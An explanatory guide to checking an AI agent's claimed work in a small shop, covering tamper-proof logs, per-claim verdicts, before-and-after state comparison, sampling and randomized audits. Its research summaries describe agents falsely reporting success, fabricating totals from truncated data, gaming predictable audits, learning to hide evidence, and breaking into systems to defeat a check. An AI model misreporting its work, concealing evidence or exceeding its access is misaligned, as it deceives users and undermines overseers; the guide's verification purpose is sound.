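Narrow rights don't suit every job. An agent that has to deal with whatever breaks overnight may need to restart servers, change settings and move data, and each restriction could leave the shop offline until morning. In that case, the owner can leave the agent's rights broad and send a copy of each log entry to an account that the agent can't enter or take over. The copies preserve a record of what the agent did, provided that each one leaves the cloud account as soon as the log receives the entry. They don't protect the database, which needs its own off-site backup.

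## From records to a verdict

Even a sound record settles nothing until someone compares it with the claim, and that comparison can go wrong. The shop's owner might read the ledger too early, download only half of it, or confirm the refunds and never notice that the agent also deleted a disk. A fixed procedure makes these errors less likely:

1. Split the report into parts that can be true or false separately.
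2. Before the run, write an acceptance condition for each part, including when it must hold.
3. Name the source that will settle each condition, and save a copy of its contents from before the run.
4. When the agent reports, stop it and withdraw its access.
5. Read each source with a login that the agent has never had.
6. Record a verdict of confirmed, refuted or undetermined for each part, and keep the reading behind it.

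The owner should name the source in advance because someone with five records to choose from can often find one that agrees with the report. Withdrawing access matters because processes the agent started can keep running after its final message. For example, a script could restart a machine after the owner has checked it.

| Part | Acceptance condition | Source | When to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
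| Fix merged | The main branch contains the fix | Hosting server | Once the agent has stopped |
| Tests pass | The new test fails on the old commit and passes on the new one; all other tests pass | Separate test service | Once the agent has stopped |
| 1,200 refunds issued | Each listed charge has exactly one successful refund | Processor's ledger | After a few days, and again after 30 |
| 12 machines off | Each named machine has stopped and uses no machine time on the next full day | Provider's list; hourly charges | At once, then two days later |
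| Nothing else changed | Every difference is one that the task allows | Lists saved before the run | Once the agent has stopped |

The agent's report doesn't mention the last part, but the owner still needs it to be true.

Software can do much of this work. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a system that accepts a claim only after checking it at its source and attaches the supporting evidence to each verdict. In a test with deliberately inserted failures, SAURON caught 97% of them and flagged 2% of the clean runs. The failures came from 13 prepared families, so it may do worse on kinds of failure the test did not include.

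### Why "could not check" is not a pass

Suppose the owner's login to the processor has expired, so the checking script reads no refunds and finds no errors. A script that can return only "pass" or "fail" will probably return "pass".

An unreadable source never makes the claim more likely, and may make it less likely. Suppose the owner is again 80% confident in the refunds (odds of 4 to 1). The ledger is unreadable 2% of the time when the claim is true but 10% of the time when it is false, because the same outage can block both the refunds and the ledger. If the owner can't read the ledger, the odds fall to 0.8 to 1, or about 44%. If the ledger is equally likely to be unreadable in both cases, the owner's confidence stays at 80%. Counting unreadable sources as passes would also reward an agent for breaking the check.

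Counting them as failures is also wrong, because an honest agent would be blamed for an outage. The check therefore needs a third verdict. *PRIME* (2026), a design for agents that review cases, records each piece of evidence as unknown, established true or established false. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) also separates two reasons for giving no verdict: nobody set a condition, or the condition exists but the evidence is insufficient. The owner can fix insufficient evidence by finding more, but a missing condition requires a decision about what "done" means.

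The weakest-link rule also works for combining the parts. The verdicts rank from "refuted" at the lowest, through "undetermined", to "confirmed", so one refuted part makes the whole report "refuted".

The owner decides separately whether to proceed, and may reasonably do so with an undetermined result when a mistake would be easy to reverse. The result should still be recorded as "undetermined", with a date and a person responsible for trying again, because otherwise people will soon treat it as a pass.

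### Half the rows

Incomplete data is more dangerous than no data because it looks like an answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models 30 multi-step tasks with real files and databases, and arranged for a tool to fail in each of 2,100 runs. The kind of failure made a large difference:

| What the tool returned | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Honest failure |
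|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data, with no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| A refusal of permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. It had added up its rows correctly, but the tool had returned only half of them. In a separate experiment, Kaynar and colleagues interfered with the same tool at the same point and varied only what it returned. Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal, so the content of the tool's reply seems to affect how often agents are wrong.

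The obvious remedies did little. Instructing the agent never to invent values reduced the rate of wrong answers across all failure types from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did not reduce it on truncated data. A monitoring system that compared answers with tool outputs lowered the overall rate to 10.8%, but lowered the rate on truncated data only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The $32,000 figure would have passed such a comparison because it matched the rows the agent had received.

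None of the four models was among the strongest available, and a stronger one might notice missing rows more often. But even DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable of the four, gave wrong answers in 27% of the truncated runs. The 38.3% may also be too low, because the truncation didn't change the data in 84 of the 307 runs where it took effect.

The owner's checking script can make the same mistake, so it needs the expected number of records. The list from before the run has 1,200 charges. If the ledger download covers only 600 of them, the other 600 are undetermined, and it would be wrong to report them as either refunded or missing.

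### Readings that are too early or too late

A reading can be complete and still out of date. What counts is the time the data describes, which may be hours before the owner opens the page. A reading is recent enough if:

*time the data describes* ≥ *time the agent stopped* + *time the effect needs*

A merged fix takes effect immediately, but the 30-day wait for refunds is too long to leave customers without an answer. The owner can give a dated verdict instead, such as "confirmed as of Friday, check again in 30 days".

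Accurate evidence can also arrive too late to help. *SSCBench* (2026), which examines tests that inject errors into agents' work, sorts runs by whether the true state comes to light in time, only after the error has had an effect, or never. If the shop emails 1,200 customers to say their money is on its way before it reads the ledger, 37 of them will already have received a false promise. The owner should therefore schedule each check before the first decision that depends on it.

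### Comparing everything before and after

A check on the agent's claims covers only what the agent chose to mention. Comparing the whole state before and after the run also reveals changes nobody asked for. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) note in *One Success Isn't Reliability* that the tests in AppWorld, the set of simulated personal apps in Advani's study, accept different ways of doing a task but detect such collateral changes. An agent that repaid the right friend but also emptied the user's shopping cart would fail these tests.

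Let *D* be the set of all differences between the two states, *R* the changes the task requires and *A* the changes it allows. The run passes if:

*R* ⊆ *D* ⊆ *A*

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The left half fails if a required change is missing, and the right half fails if the agent changed anything outside the task.

Li and colleagues built ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test system that applies this idea to office work. It has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the "special requests" field is still empty. The agent passes only if the request is on the booking and the support ticket has the right resolution. The system compares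 the final database with one the designers prepared in advance, so any extra change also causes a failure.

Each model attempted each task 20 times. For 12 of the models, Li and colleagues looked at what the 79,853 failed attempts had in common:

| Feature of the failed attempt | Share |
|---|---|
| It ended with a normal closing message | 84.9% |
| It also included a tool call that changes data | 80.9% |
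| In addition, the last tool reply contained no explicit error | 67.2% |
| It left a wrong value in a record | 77.6% |
| It left an extra, unrequested change | 43.3% |
| It left out a required change | 25.4% |

Two-thirds of the failures would therefore have passed a check that looked for a closing message, a data-changing call and no error at the end. A valid tool call can still refund the wrong order. These failures aren't all false success reports, though, because a normal closing message may admit that the task failed. Some of the 12 models failed almost every task, so they account for a large share of the failures.

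The repeated attempts showed that one success proves little. Claude Opus 5, which had the highest average at 66.5%, passed 241 tasks all 20 times and never passed 106. It sometimes passed and sometimes failed the other 160, even though the request was the same each time, so a shop that has checked an agent's refunds one day still has to check them the next.

Whole-state comparison is easier in a test than in a business. In ThinkingBox, only the agent can change the records, and each task has exactly one correct final state. In the shop, customers place orders and colleagues issue refunds while the agent works. If the agent has its own account, the owner can set aside changes that other accounts made and ask someone to explain the rest. A list of 20 unexplained changes is manageable, but a list of 2,000 probably means that the allowed set *A* is too narrow.

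Two snapshots also can't show a change that the agent made and then reversed, or the order of its actions. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training task in which an agent had to archive certain files before deleting them. The original check accepted runs that created an extra, forbidden archive. The repaired check compares the complete final set of files with the expected set, and checks the action history to confirm that the agent archived the files before deleting them.

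### A false report that earned full marks

Checking only the final state can also miss a false report. In another case from Huang and colleagues, a model had to deliver audio clips by an approved route. In two runs, it first tried a route it had no permission to use, and the tool rejected the attempt. The model acknowledged the error in one run, but in the other it told the user that it had delivered the clips. In both runs it later got permission and delivered the clips properly, and both runs received full reward.

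The automatic check had examined the choice of clips, the delivery receipt and the final state, but not the conversation. Training on this task would therefore reward a false reply as much as the truthful one. A coding agent had written the check without the safeguards that Huang and colleagues propose. This single case can't show how common the problem is, but ThinkingBox has the same gap in 477 of its 507 tasks, where the final message doesn't affect the score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could do the work, misreport it and still pass.

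A false interim report can cause harm even if it later becomes true, because someone may act on it first. Reports therefore need their own check, such as FaithDetector's comparison of each claim with the earlier records. For each part, the owner then has one result for whether the condition holds and another for whether the report was accurate when the agent wrote it.

### Checking 100 refunds out of 1,200

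A program can compare all 1,200 refunds with the ledger in seconds. When a check takes a person's time, such as phoning customers to ask whether the money arrived, the owner may do it for only a sample of the refunds.

Suppose 37 refunds failed and the owner picks 100 at random. The chance that the first failed refund is outside the sample is 1,100/1,200. If it is, the chance for the second is 1,099/1,199, and so on. In general, for *N* refunds, *k* failures and a sample of *n*:

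*chance of finding at least one failure* = 1 − (*N* − *n*)/*N* × (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … (*k* fractions in all)

With 37 failures, the fractions multiply to about 0.04, so the owner has a 96% chance of finding at least one. The chance falls quickly when failures are rare:

| Failed refunds | Chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 37 | 96% |
| 12 | 65% |
| 5 | 35% |
| 2 | 16% |
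| 1 | 8% |

One failure refutes "1,200 refunds issued", but a sample of 100 would contain only about three of the 37 failures, and the owner would still have to find the others. If all 100 are fine, the owner can rule out 34 or more failures with 95% confidence, but not 33. To have a 95% chance of catching a single bad refund, the owner would have to check 1,140 of them.

The sample should come from the original list of double charges. If the owner picks from the refunds in the ledger, the sample can't include a refund that the agent never requested. The choice also has to be unpredictable. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an agent gaming the system can defeat a predictable audit by doing the items it expects to be checked properly and neglecting the rest.

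### When random audits deter

Random checks might also discourage false reports in the first place. The standard economic model, which goes back to Gary Becker in 1968, is that people are deterred from breaking a rule if:

*chance of being caught* × *penalty* > *gain from breaking it*

A large penalty can therefore make up for rare inspections. This has a limit for people, because nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, argue that AI agents are different because the company that trains an agent also writes its objective, including the size of the penalties. In their model, rare audits deter every type of agent, provided that the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance what the auditor will check.

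If the agent can hide evidence, more auditing can backfire. Here is a much simpler version of the argument, with invented numbers. In training, a false success report earns 10 points, an admitted failure earns nothing, and a false report that an audit exposes costs 40. The agent can pay 1 point to hide the evidence, after which an audit finds it only 10% of the time. Its average scores are then:

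| Chance of an audit | False report, evidence left alone | False report, evidence hidden | Admitted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 8.2 | 0 |
| 30% | −2.0 | 7.8 | 0 |

At a 1% audit rate, hiding the evidence isn't worth the trouble. At 30%, an agent that can't hide evidence does best by admitting failure, but an agent that can hide evidence does best by lying and then hiding it. The penalty would have to exceed 300 points to deter the second agent, and no penalty would be large enough if hiding always worked.

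Gans and Holden conclude that when an agent can erase evidence, deterrence has to come from making concealment harder or violations less rewarding. Credit for stopping honestly makes violations less rewarding by comparison. If an admitted failure earned 8 points in the example, the agent would prefer it to the 7.8 points for a hidden lie at the 30% audit rate. But the credit must stay well below the reward for real success, or the agent will learn to give up on anything difficult.

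*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated training. After a penalty was introduced, the agent learned to work honestly on tasks it could solve. On unsolvable tasks, it learned to cheat and hide it, unless the reward for an honest report was high enough. Using three independent monitors instead of one lowered the necessary reward by about a fifth. The simulation used only one learning algorithm, and its agent knew which tasks were solvable, which real agents often don't know.

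The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits part of this account. According to Gans and Holden, many of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by unauthorised means, but kept attacking other systems to defeat an expected check on how they had got them. A published description of the test had led the agents to expect this check, but OpenAI's grader did not perform it. The expectation of oversight did change the agents' behaviour, but much of the change was towards concealment.

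This model warrants some caution because it yields a theoretical prediction rather than a measured rate, as Nordqvist (2026) stresses in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*. It also covers only agents that understand how they are scored and respond to it, and penalties don't deter honest mistakes like the $32,000 total. The shop can't set training penalties, so its own audits mainly detect errors.

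Very large penalties are also risky when audits make mistakes, because training would then punish honest agents severely. False alarms also take up people's time. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, studied regulators and companies rather than AI agents and found that partial investment in monitoring can lead to congestion instead of deterrence, especially when people must review the flagged cases.

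The conclusion about evidence is stronger than the one about penalties, because a record that the agent can't erase helps whether a false report was a lie or a mistake, and whether or not anyone can punish the agent. The shop's owner can also easily give credit for honest failure, at least in the instructions, by telling the agent that a list of failed refunds is an acceptable result.

### The verdict on the shop's agent

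The agent reported at 3 p.m. on Tuesday. The owner withdrew its access, read the repository and the list of machines that afternoon, and read the ledger and the hourly charges on Friday.

| Part | What the owner found | Verdict | Was the report accurate when written? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix merged | The main branch contains the fix, and the expected account merged it | Confirmed | Yes |
| Tests pass | The new test fails on the old commit and passes on the new one; all 412 older tests also pass on the new one | Confirmed for that commit | Yes |
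| 1,200 refunds issued | 1,163 settled, 37 rejected | Refuted | Only about the requests, which were still pending |
| 12 machines off | All 12 had stopped on Tuesday afternoon, but each ran from 1 to 3 a.m. on Wednesday | Refuted | Yes |
| Nothing else changed | No unexplained machines, disks, refunds or branch rules; no list of access keys from before the run | Undetermined | The agent made no claim |

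The report as a whole is refuted if it takes the lowest verdict of its parts, but the separate verdicts are more useful. The fix works, and 1,163 customers have their money. The other 37 need another form of payment. A scheduled job is probably starting the machines every night, so the owner should look for that job before blaming the agent. The provider may list when each access key was created, which could settle the last part without a list from before the run.

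Whether customers now pay only once is also undetermined, because the shop hasn't deployed the new commit yet. The count of 1,163 refunds is provisional until the owner reads the ledger again in 30 days.
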